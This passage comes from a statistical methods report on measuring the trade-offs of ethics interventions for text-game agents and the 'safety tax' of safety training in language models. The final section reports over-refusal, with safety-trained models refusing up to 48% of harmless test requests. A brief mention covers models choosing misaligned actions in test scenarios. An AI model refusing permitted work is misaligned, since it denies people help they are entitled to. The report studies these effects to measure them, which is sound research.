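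No single agent achieves all these low scores. Mujtaba and colleagues also found negative correlations between deception and killing, perhaps because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. An agent steered away from lying might therefore kill more. In their appendix, they steer agents away from two kinds of violation at once, which reduces total violations to 96.8 at 14.1 points. A mixture of RL-AC and random play with the same points would have 100.8 (own calculation), so the method produces fewer total violations than the mixture when it has more than one target.

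### Comparing the curve with stopping early

Hendrycks and colleagues deserve credit for including another crude alternative in the Jiminy Cricket study, which was to stop CALM early. They calculated what CALM's scores would have been if every episode had ended after n commands, for every n from zero to the maximum, and plotted the results as a curve. They did the same for CMPS, which did less harm than CALM at every n.

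CALM stopped early is a harder baseline to beat than a mixture of CALM and an agent that does nothing, because stopping early keeps the easy points. Suppose that CALM earned three quarters of its points and did half of its harm in the first half of each episode (these proportions are invented). Stopping halfway would give a harm score of 1.57 and a task score of 2.76%. Doing nothing in half of the episodes would give the same harm score but a task score of only 1.84%.

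Mujtaba and colleagues don't report such a test, but their averages allow a rough version. If RL-AC played 56% of the games and did nothing in the others, it would earn 15.6 points with about 60 violations (own calculation). Shaping earns the same points with 100.1 violations, and the mixture would also score lower than shaping on each of the ten kinds of violation. Even the oracle, with 13.1 points and 82.3 violations, would do worse than a mixture that played 47% of the games, which would earn the same points with about 50 violations.

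This counts against shaping only where inaction is harmless. If the agent has to act, random play is the better policy to mix in. A paper can include both mixtures and let readers decide which applies to them.

### Why a weighted sum skips part of the curve

Many researchers reduce the two scores to one by subtracting a penalty for harm:

U = points − w · violations

They then train or select the agent with the highest U and repeat this for different weights w. The procedure is simple, but it cannot find some undominated agents at any weight. In the MACHIAVELLI results, the unchanged agent has the highest U for weights below 0.036, RL-AC for weights from there to 1.43, and shaping at α = 1 for higher weights (own calculation). Shaping at α = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8 never has the highest U, although no agent in the table dominates these four.

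The plot shows why. Agents with equal U lie on a straight line, and raising U moves the line towards more points and fewer violations. The last agent the line touches has the highest U. The four intermediate settings lie in a hollow, or concave part of the front, between RL-AC and α = 1, so one of those two always has a higher U than any of the four.

Hayes and colleagues had a related problem when they trained agents to control a dam, with flooding and unmet water demand as the two harms. They drew 30 weightings at random and trained an agent for each, but nearly all the results fell in one small region. A method designed to find varied solutions produced a much wider spread and needed training only once.

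Agents in the hollow matter only if mixing other agents is unacceptable. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines the *convex hull* as the policies that no mixture of other policies dominates, which excludes the four intermediate settings. For example, if RL-AC played 23% of the games and shaping at α = 1 played the rest, they would average 15.6 points, the same as α = 0.5, with 97.3 violations instead of 100.1 (own calculation). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when agents may randomise their actions, the average scores they can reach form a convex shape, so the front of all possible agents has no hollows. In that case, a hollow in a published plot means that the plot leaves out better combinations of scores that agents could reach.

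Mixtures can even be ethically preferable. Suppose one policy gives all the benefit to Ann and another gives it all to Ben. Choosing between them by coin toss gives each person half the benefit on average. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for welfare measures that favour this kind of equality, some random policy does at least as well as the best non-random one.

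But a fair average does little for someone who meets the agent only once. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that no average could justify a small chance of opening a dam and flooding the town below. They distinguish cases where people care about the average over many runs from cases where every run has to be acceptable. Authors should say which case they have in mind.

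### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers who want one number for a whole front often use its *hypervolume*. With two measures, this is the area between the front and a reference point, which they choose to be worse than the agents of interest. A larger area means a better front.

We do the calculation for the MACHIAVELLI agents without shaping in strips, using a reference point of 10 game points and 170 violations. For each range of points, we find the fewest violations by any agent that earns at least that many points, subtract this number from 170, and multiply the result by the width of the range (own calculation).

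| Range of game points | Best agent | Width | Distance below 170 | Area |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 to 12.39 | LLaMA 2 with ethical instruction | 2.39 | 73.02 | 175 |
| 12.39 to 12.84 | LLaMA 2 | 0.45 | 66.42 | 30 |
| 12.84 to 27.65 | RL-AC | 14.81 | 64.30 | 952 |
| 27.65 to 29.67 | Unchanged agent | 2.02 | 7.95 | 16 |

The total area without shaping is 1,173. Adding the two shaping agents from the main results, α = 0.5 and α = 1, raises it by 21 to 1,194, a gain of 1.8%. If the reference point is 10 game points and 110 violations instead, the area without shaping is only 98, so the same two agents still add 21 units, but the gain is 22%.

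The choice of agents affects the result just as much (own calculations, again with the first reference point). If we leave out RL-AC, the best earlier method, the two shaping agents add 52%. If we keep RL-AC and include all six strengths of shaping, the shaping agents add 2.6% instead of 1.8%, so a team can increase its hypervolume by testing more settings of the same method. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only between methods that have the same reference point, the same competing methods and a similar number of settings.

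The hypervolume has no natural meaning. Hayes and colleagues note that one extreme agent that nobody would use can add a large area to it, while a valuable agent close to existing ones adds almost none. In their dam experiment, one round of training nearly doubled the average benefit to users with a range of preferences but increased the hypervolume by only 30%. They recommend measures based on what users would gain, such as the average benefit over a plausible range of preferences, or the most that any user would lose by having one set of agents instead of another.

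For ethics interventions, a convenient version is to ask how many points are available to somebody who will accept a given level of harm:

| Most violations accepted | Best agent without shaping | Best agent with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | Unchanged agent, 29.67 points | The same |
| 110 | RL-AC, 27.65 points | The same |
| 103 | LLaMA 2 with ethical instruction, 12.39 points | α = 0.4, 16.7 points |
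| 100 | LLaMA 2 with ethical instruction, 12.39 points | α = 0.6, 14.9 points |
| 95 | None | α = 1, 11.9 points |

Shaping makes no difference to users who accept 105.7 violations or more. For stricter users, it raises the achievable game score by up to 4.3 points, and for the strictest, the only agent that meets their limit is a shaped one. Readers can use these results directly, unlike a 1.8% or 22% gain in area.

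### Fronts with many measures

Pareto dominance is almost useless when a study has many measures, because one agent rarely matches or beats another on all of them. If two agents' scores were unrelated, the first would have a 1 in 4 chance of dominating the second on two measures, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance on sixteen (own calculation). Dominance is more common in practice because harm scores usually rise and fall together, but it is still too rare to help much.

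The main results of Mujtaba and colleagues contain sixteen such measures: game points, ten kinds of violation, four kinds of power-seeking, and disutility. They cover seven agents besides the oracle, and none of these seven dominates another on the sixteen measures (own comparison). Even the random agent is undominated. Shaping at α = 1 scores lower than random play on all fifteen kinds of harm, but it earns 11.9 game points to random play's 11.98. That 0.08-point difference is enough to put random play on the Pareto front. The claim that an agent is on the front is therefore weak in a study with many measures.

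Merging the measures makes dominance informative again but hides differences among them. Hayes and colleagues give the example of traffic lights that keep a city's total pollution low while pollution around a school is high. They suggest splitting the measure in two once someone notices the problem. A study of harm could reasonably compromise by plotting task score against grave violations and, separately, against lesser ones, with the full table in an appendix. The team should choose the grouping before it sees the results, because with sixteen measures some grouping will probably favour any given method.

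### Uncertainty around a front

Every point on a front is an estimate, although the front usually looks exact. Mujtaba and colleagues report ranges such as 100.1 ± 4.0 for total violations at α = 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for error bars. The ± values are standard deviations across agents steered away from different kinds of violation, so they don't show how much the result would change with new training runs. The study can't estimate that variation because it used only one trained agent per game.

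The unchanged agent's deception score varies greatly between games. Mujtaba and colleagues report a score of 142 with a standard deviation of 139 over the ten games, compared with a score of 79 and a standard deviation of 14 for shaping at α = 0.5. If the ten games are a sample of similar games, the standard error is about 44 for the unchanged agent and 4 for the shaped one (own calculation). The starting point of the trade-off curve is therefore much less certain than the rest of it.

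Small errors can also change which agents count as dominated. RL-AC dominates shaping at α = 0.2 by only 0.3 violations, so a few different playthroughs could put the shaped agent back on the front. The practical choice would hardly change, because RL-AC would still earn eight more game points for almost the same harm. Authors can avoid overweighting such differences by reporting the gap on each axis when they say that an agent is dominated.

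Selecting agents for the front also introduces bias, because agents with lucky scores are more likely to be selected. Suppose five settings are equally good and each measured harm score has a standard error of 2. On average, the best-scoring of the five will look about 2.3 better than it really is (own calculation). Hayes and colleagues warn that users may then pick the wrong agent and get less from it than they expected. They recommend re-evaluating each agent on the front, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses.

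With several seeds per setting, a team can also estimate how secure each agent's place on the front is. It can resample the training runs with replacement a thousand times, recompute the front each time, and report the share of samples in which each agent is undominated. An agent that is on the front in 95% of the samples deserves more confidence than one that is on it in half of them, though the two look the same on the usual plot.

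## Testing whether the task cost is small

CMPS scored 3.64% on average and CALM 3.68%, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that task performance did not suffer. But a small average difference can come from a noisy study as well as from an intervention that doesn't reduce performance. Researchers often check such a difference with a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. They call the difference non-significant if that probability is above 5%.

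A non-significant loss in task performance is weak evidence that there is no loss. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that such a result can mean either that two agents perform equally well or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Relying on the test also favours careless work, since a team that trains fewer agents is more likely to find "no significant loss".

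### Setting a margin and testing against it

A *non-inferiority* test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the intervention does meaningful damage to the task score, and the data have to rule that out:

1. Before running the experiment, choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that would still count as no meaningful loss.
2. Run both agents on the same tasks and calculate the change in score on each task.
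3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average change. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.
4. Claim a low cost only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

If the margin is a loss of 0.5 points, an interval of −0.3 to +0.2 for the change in task score supports the claim that the task cost is small. An interval of −0.7 to +0.6 does not, because it includes losses larger than the margin, even though both intervals contain zero. *Equivalence* is a stricter claim, because the interval must also exclude a meaningful gain. Non-inferiority, which requires ruling out only a meaningful loss, is enough here because a higher task score would not weaken the claim.

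*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an "efficiency gain" as a non-inferior outcome and reduced use of some resource, where the 95% interval for the reduction excludes zero. Replacing the resource with harm gives a good definition of an ethical gain with little loss in task performance. The interval for the reduction in harm has to exclude zero, and the interval for the change in task score has to stay within the non-inferiority margin.

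The margin is the hardest choice. Three large medical trials listed in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) used margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 percentage points, but none of these would make sense in Jiminy Cricket, where CALM earns only 3.68% of the points. With a margin of 8, an agent that earned nothing would pass. For the same reason, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which uses a margin of 2 points for safety scores, warns that a fixed margin has different implications at different baselines. Setting the margin as a share of the baseline's score is safer.

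Another approach requires the changed agent to keep a fixed share of the baseline's advantage. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, allows a loss of half the effect of an established method or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. (The *standard error* is the typical error of an average.) In Jiminy Cricket, half of CALM's advantage over random play is 1.40 points, or 38% of CALM's score (own calculation). An agent that lost this much would still be clearly better than random, but few people would call the loss small. Another drawback is that noisier measurements can allow a larger loss under the second part of the rule.

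### The interval for CMPS

Hendrycks and colleagues did not set a margin, and the main text of their paper gives no error bars. But we can calculate an interval from their table of results for each game if we treat the 25 games as a sample of similar games. All results in this part are this report's own calculations from that table.

The changes in task score have a standard deviation of 0.96 points. Dividing by √25 gives a standard error of 0.19, and multiplying this by 2.064, the Student's t value for 25 observations, gives a margin of error of 0.40.

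| Measure | Average change | 95% interval | Relative to CALM's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task score | −0.04 points | −0.44 to +0.35 | −12% to +10% |
| Harm score | −1.23 | −2.14 to −0.32 | −68% to −10% |

The harm result passes its half of the test, although the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The task score passes if the margin is 15% of CALM's score, but fails if it is 5% or 10%. A 12% loss in task score may be worth accepting for a large reduction in harm, but it is still a trade-off.

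The interval for the task score is wide because large gains and losses in individual games cancel out:

| Game | CALM | CMPS | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sherlock | 4.40% | 2.30% | −2.10 |
| Ballyhoo | 2.47% | 1.01% | −1.46 |
| Enchanter | 1.79% | 3.57% | +1.78 |
| Hitchhiker | 7.94% | 9.81% | +1.87 |

CMPS scored higher than CALM in 13 games, lower in 11 and the same in one. On average, a game's score moved up or down by 0.70 points, which is 19% of CALM's average score. Some of these changes may be effects of the classifier and others luck. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran CMPS again, it averaged only 1.72% in Enchanter, so the apparent doubling there may have been luck.

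Comparing the agents game by game makes the interval much narrower. CALM's scores range from −0.09% in Starcross to 12.19% in Zork III, and an unpaired calculation would include all that variation as uncertainty, giving an interval from about −1.8 to +1.7 points.

The calculation for harm has a weakness. The t distribution suits roughly symmetrical data, but two games, Starcross and Moonmist, supply half of the total reduction. A *bootstrap* does not need symmetry. It draws a sample of 25 games at random from the original 25, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and records the average change. After thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. About one sample in eight would contain neither game, and in those samples the fall in harm would average only 0.64.

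A bootstrap interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.2 for the fall in harm, or 16% to 70% of CALM's score, and from about −0.4 to +0.3 for the task score. These limits are estimated from the probabilities involved, not simulated, but they are close enough to the first set to leave the conclusions unchanged.

### Games, seeds, episodes and steering targets

An error bar is useful only if readers know what varied. If a study has G games, S training runs per game and E episodes per run, and the runs are independent, the variance of the average change is

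(V_game + V_seed / S + V_episode / (S · E)) / G

V_game is how much the true effect differs between games, V_seed is how much it differs between training runs with different seeds, and V_episode is how much it differs between episodes played by the same agents. Adding episodes reduces only the V_episode term, adding seeds reduces the V_seed and V_episode terms, and adding games reduces all three.

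Krishnamachari warns against counting observations that are not independent. He gives the example of simulating a million data packets in a single run, which counts as one experiment. The Jiminy Cricket averages similarly cover 6,250 episodes per method, if each of the 125 experiments contributes its last 50. Treating these episodes as independent would make the interval about 16 times too narrow if they varied as much as the games do (own calculation).

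Three papers on ethical agents in text games report a spread, and it means something different in each:

| Paper | Training runs | What the reported spread covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ammanabrolu and colleagues | Five seeds per experiment | Variation between training runs |
| Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action* | Three seeds per method | Variation between training runs |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | One agent per game | Variation between agents steered away from different kinds of conduct |

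Ammanabrolu and colleagues state that the standard deviation of an agent's overall performance never exceeds 0.1. They used an analysis of variance to check whether all the agents' averages could be equal, then a Tukey test to compare each pair, adjusting for the number of pairs. If all five agents had a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference would need to reach 0.19 to be significant. GALAD's lead of 0.14 points over CMPS+ in task score would be significant only if the standard deviations were about 0.07 or less (own calculations).

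Variation between seeds shows how much retraining the agents on the same games might change the result, but not what would happen in other games, which is a harder test for GALAD. In the next table, the seed intervals assume the maximum standard deviation of 0.1, and the game intervals use the same method as for CMPS (own calculations).

| GALAD's lead | Average | 95% interval, seeds | 95% interval, games |
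|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less harm than CMPS | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.51 |
| Less harm than CMPS+ | 0.90 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.43 to 1.37 |
| Higher task score than CMPS+ | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.28 | −0.16 to 0.42 |

The figure here is 0.13, rather than the 0.14 in the printed averages, because of rounding. The abstract reports the first and third comparisons. It is not clear that either would hold in a new set of similar games, but the reduction in harm compared with CMPS+ probably would.

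Li and colleagues trained agents to earn points while keeping harm below a limit. During training, a penalty weight rises while predicted harm exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. They used the games' own moral labels and plotted results for five games, with shaded bands of one standard deviation. In the game Suspect, they report "the same game score" with less harm. They base this claim of equivalence on three runs and set no margin for how much the scores could differ.

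Readers may also mistake such a band for a 95% interval. With three runs, the 95% interval for an agent's average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, so the band is far too narrow. The interval extends about 1.2 standard deviations with five runs and about 0.7 with ten (own calculations).

Mujtaba and colleagues used several seeds only to fix the random choices in each trained agent's playthroughs. Steering targets are also unlike seeds because the differences between targets are themselves a finding. Developers who care about deception need the result for the agent steered away from deception, with its own interval.

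### Guidance from reinforcement learning and language-model evaluation

Results from a few training runs can be misleading. Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained the same algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended bootstrap intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

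Agarwal and colleagues apply the interquartile mean to the scores of individual runs. The Jiminy Cricket papers do not report those scores, but the interquartile mean can also summarise the changes in the 25 games. From CALM to CMPS, the interquartile mean of the change in task score is −0.04 points, the same as the ordinary mean. For the fall in harm, the interquartile mean is 0.55 and the ordinary mean is 1.23 (own calculations). The interquartile mean describes a typical game better, but it is a poor choice as the only harm score because it can leave out the games in which an agent did the most damage.

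More recent guidance concerns language models, where the sample is usually a set of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, for the same reason pairing helped with CMPS. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to more than two models. The extended method treats the questions as a random sample and the language models as fixed, much as the intervals above treat games and agents.

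Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct values are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large (own calculation). One cause is treating related answers as independent. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, correcting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error.

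According to an author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should state what varied and whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. For text-game agents, a sentence such as "± is the standard deviation over five training runs, averaged over 25 games" would be enough. Krishnamachari also recommends at least 10 seeds, preferably 30. He considers the bootstrap too optimistic with fewer than about eight observations, so a study with three or five seeds should use the t distribution if its assumptions are reasonable.

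### GALAD's agent trained to behave badly

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also argue that ethical behaviour and task performance need not conflict. Their evidence includes GALAD−, an agent whose moral filter they reversed so that the language model would favour commands judged to be bad. They write that it did worse "across all metrics" than GALAD, CMPS, CMPS+ and a version of GALAD with a classifier. They conclude that altruism is sometimes necessary for better task performance.

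| Agent | Harm score | Task score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GALAD− (reversed filter) | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD with a classifier | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with penalties in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with oracle | 0.45 | 3.52% |

The tables do not fully match this statement. GALAD− does more harm than the four agents named, but its task score is 0.10 points higher than CMPS's. Over the 25 games, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.37 to +0.58, so the results don't establish which of the two plays better. GALAD's lead of 0.27 points over GALAD− is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.77 (own calculations).

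GALAD− did slightly less harm than CALM, which had no moral training. If the reversed filter weights each training example by the probability that its command is bad, ordinary commands such as "go north" would get very little weight. GALAD− might then play worse than GALAD because it learned less about the games, not because harmful behaviour is a poor strategy.

Even a clear failure by GALAD− would not show that ethical behaviour does not reduce task performance. Seeking out harm for its own sake and avoiding harm both distract an agent from the task, so either agent could do worse than one that ignores morality. A comparison with an agent that has the same game data but no moral filter is again missing.

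The other versions of GALAD suggest that how much task performance is lost depends on the method. The version that subtracted a penalty from the reward for bad acts scored 35% lower on the task than GALAD and did more harm. With the oracle, harm fell by 64% and the task score by 6% (own calculations). The main comparison is better evidence that the two goals need not conflict, because GALAD had both the lowest harm and the highest task score of five agents.

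### How many games and seeds a small margin needs

Teams can estimate the necessary sample before they start. If the intervention truly costs nothing, the number of games that gives a study an 80% chance of demonstrating this is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the change between games and m is the margin. For CMPS and CALM, s was 0.96 points, and 5% of CALM's score is 0.18 points. In the comparison of GALAD and CMPS+, for which Ammanabrolu and colleagues averaged five seeds, s was 0.70. The table uses both values and adds two games to each result because s is itself an estimate (own calculations).

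| Margin, as a share of CALM's score | Games needed if s = 0.96 | Games needed if s = 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 215 | 115 |
| 10% | 55 | 30 |
| 15% | 26 | 15 |

Jiminy Cricket has 25 games, so a study on the scale of the CMPS experiment should support a margin of about 15%. A margin of 5% would take about 860 games if the true loss were 2.5%, about four times as many as if it were zero. Detecting a true loss of 5% with an ordinary significance test takes about the number of games in the first row.

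Extra seeds cannot fully replace extra games. With five starting points per game, 215 games and one seed require 1,075 training runs per method, while 115 games and five seeds require 2,875. The main obstacle to the first design is the number of games, because someone has to label the moral events in each one.

A team needs fewer runs if it limits its claim to the 25 games. Only the variation between training runs then matters, and if it is as small as Ammanabrolu and colleagues report, about six seeds would be enough for a margin of 5%. That is 750 runs per method, or up to 9,000 processor hours at their 12 hours per run (own calculations). The paper would have to say that the result applies to these games and may not hold in others.

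A team that lacks the resources for either design can report the interval and avoid the words "no loss". *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) does this for one experiment. Because the experiment had no preset margin, the paper describes intervals that contain zero as "no detectable incremental effect, not equivalence". *PRISM* (2026) uses a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were in. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory because nobody had established beforehand that 7 points was negligible.

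*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) offers the most useful format for a small study. It does not choose a margin at all and reports the smallest one that the data would support, which leaves readers to decide whether that is small enough. For CMPS, such a report could read:

Over 25 games, CMPS's task score was 0.04 percentage points lower than CALM's (95% interval: 0.44 lower to 0.35 higher). For similar games, the data are compatible with anything from an average loss of 12% of CALM's score to an average gain of 10%.

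## Measuring the cost of safety training in language models

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave well can make it worse at mathematics, programming or conversation. Researchers call this lost performance the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues first studied it in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues used the newer name, *safety tax*, for the loss in *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

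The survey defines the tax as training on safety data that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Including "inevitably" in the definition presupposes a loss that experiments are supposed to test for. A neutral definition is a reference model's task score minus the safety-trained model's score, which can be positive, zero or negative.

### Choosing the reference model

A language model is trained in several stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, instruction training teaches it to answer requests, and some models then get reasoning training. The reference score can come from any of these stages.

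Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In one dataset, SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses. In the other, DirectRefusal, its only thought is always "I should not answer this question!" The accuracy below is the average over two mathematics tests (AIME24 and MATH500) and a science test (GPQA). The harm score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

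| Version | Accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowers the reasoning model's score by 7.1 percentage points, and training with DirectRefusal lowers it by 30.9. Compared with the model before reasoning training, the score is 15.6 points higher with SafeChain and 8.3 points lower with DirectRefusal (own calculations). Huang and colleagues use the reasoning model as their reference, which is right for measuring the effect of safety training alone. The earlier model would suit a developer who wants to know whether reasoning and safety training together were worthwhile.

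Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax with an earlier reference:

tax = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(safe model)

Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Instruction training usually happens between these two stages and can raise many of the scores, so the formula could give a negative tax even if safety training lowered them. The experiments, however, start from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which already scored 57% and 45% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests. The measured tax therefore includes only the performance lost through additional safety training, not any lost through earlier training.

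*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each reasoning model with itself just before safety training. This is a better match, but the method also trains the model on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. That reasoning training could hide a loss from safety training, much as the extra game data could for the text-game agent GALAD. A fairer reference would be the same model after the reasoning training alone. The paper uses such a reference in its mathematical derivation but not in its main results.

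In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) came closer to this design in a small experiment. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 ordinary examples for one version and 20,000 safety examples for the other. The two additions weren't perfectly matched, because the ordinary examples were in six languages and the safety examples were only in English. On harmless English requests, a language model acting as judge favoured the version without safety data, with a win rate of 57.9%.

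### Counting only losses

The definition in SAVeR² treats every gain as a tax of zero:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

This rule makes sense for true scores, since a model that improved has lost nothing. But measured scores contain noise, and the rule removes errors in one direction only. Suppose safety training has no effect and the measured change has a standard error of 2 points. About half of all studies would then report no tax and the rest a positive one, for an average of 0.8 points. If the true loss were 1 point, 31% of studies would still report zero (own calculations, assuming normally distributed errors).

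For SAVeR² itself, average task scores changed by +1.45, −0.68 and +0.49 points in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The plain average is a gain of 0.42 points, while the rule gives an average tax of 0.23 points (own calculations). The gain at 14 billion parameters depends on a single question, because AIME24 has only 30 questions and one more correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. Reporting the signed change with an interval would avoid both problems, and comparing it with a non-inferiority margin would then show whether the possible loss is small enough.

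### How large the measured losses are

Developers can also train for safety earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. Before any further training, the model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model that went through the same stages without the added documents.

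The next table compares the average task scores in the four studies that measured them. The changes and several of the averages are this report's own calculations. "Projection" is the method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues.

| Intervention | General tests | Before or without | After or with | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | 3 | 63.4 | 56.3 | 7.1 | 11% |
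| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | 3 | 63.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 49% |
| Ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 5.1 | 9% |
| The same with projection | 6 | 56.9 | 55.0 | 1.9 | 3% |
| SAVeR², 7B | 5 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Alignment documents throughout pretraining | 7 | 49.3 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 9% |
| Alignment documents only at the end | 7 | 49.3 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 4% |

The rows use different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the task scores has an error bar, but the error in Huang and colleagues' scores can be roughly estimated from the number of questions. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 23 to 39 points for DirectRefusal's loss, so that loss is clearly real. For SafeChain, the interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 16. Nearly half of SafeChain's average loss comes from three AIME24 questions, because the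 average gives AIME24 the same weight as MATH500, which has 500 questions. Pooling all 728 questions gives SafeChain a loss of 5.2 points, with an interval of 1 to 9 (own calculations). Comparing results question by question could narrow these intervals.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems "unavoidable", but they tested only one training method on two small datasets. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give other results. One of their additional models, LIMO32B, does not show a trade-off with SafeChain, because it lost performance without becoming safer. Its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harm score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

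The two 2026 methods try to prevent such losses by altering the training steps. A *gradient* describes how a model's error changes as its parameters change, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculate gradients on a small set of general examples and remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along them:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient and the columns of U represent the directions for general ability. If g is (3, −1) and general ability depends only on the second coordinate, g̃ is (3, 0). SAVeR² makes a similar correction only when the safety step would harm reasoning, so it would change (3, −1) to (3, 0) but could leave (3, 1) unchanged.

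Both guarantees hold only approximately, for small steps and for the abilities that the chosen examples represent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues state this limit clearly, but the abstract of *SAVeR²* describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a relative loss of 15%. Without the added reasoning data, it fell to 30.1%.

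The headline figure for projection also needs careful reading. The abstract reports that on Qwen2.5 7B, the "average performance gain" rises from 33.98% to 42.74% when projection is added to ordinary safety training. This gain is the average of the relative changes on ten tests, four of which are safety tests. The score on one safety test, WildChat, rises from 16.0 to 63.6, or 298%, which accounts for 70% of the 42.74. About 86% of the difference between the two headline figures comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the model scores 0.53% after ordinary safety training and 3.03% with projection (own calculations). Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to consult the individual tests. The six-test averages in the table support their main claim more directly, and for Llama 3.1 8B the relative loss also shrinks, from 13% to 3%.

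Tice and colleagues call the effect of alignment pretraining on general capabilities "marginal" and put the average loss at 2 to 4 percentage points, which is up to 9% in relative terms. They also describe scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as largely consistent, but these fell from 53% to 47% in two of the three versions. The largest loss was on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 66% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's margin over chance fell by about two thirds, from 16 points to 5 (own calculation).

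The alignment documents may not account for the whole loss in task score. The original training text had been tuned on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat training with several seeds. Their error bars for misaligned choices cover eight prompt wordings, not repeated training. The fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9% is far too large for wording to explain, but it is harder to say how much of the two-point loss in task score is due to chance.

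### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of mathematics and science contain few requests that sound dangerous. A model can keep its full score on them while refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless way of stopping a computer program. *Over-refusal* tests collect requests of this sort. Sun, Liu and colleagues used three such tests on their 7B model:

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Average safety score |
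|---|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SAVeR² without harmless training examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless training examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Training on harmless examples more than halved false refusals and lowered safety by only three points. But the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as before safety training. These refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because the tests consist of requests chosen to resemble dangerous ones.

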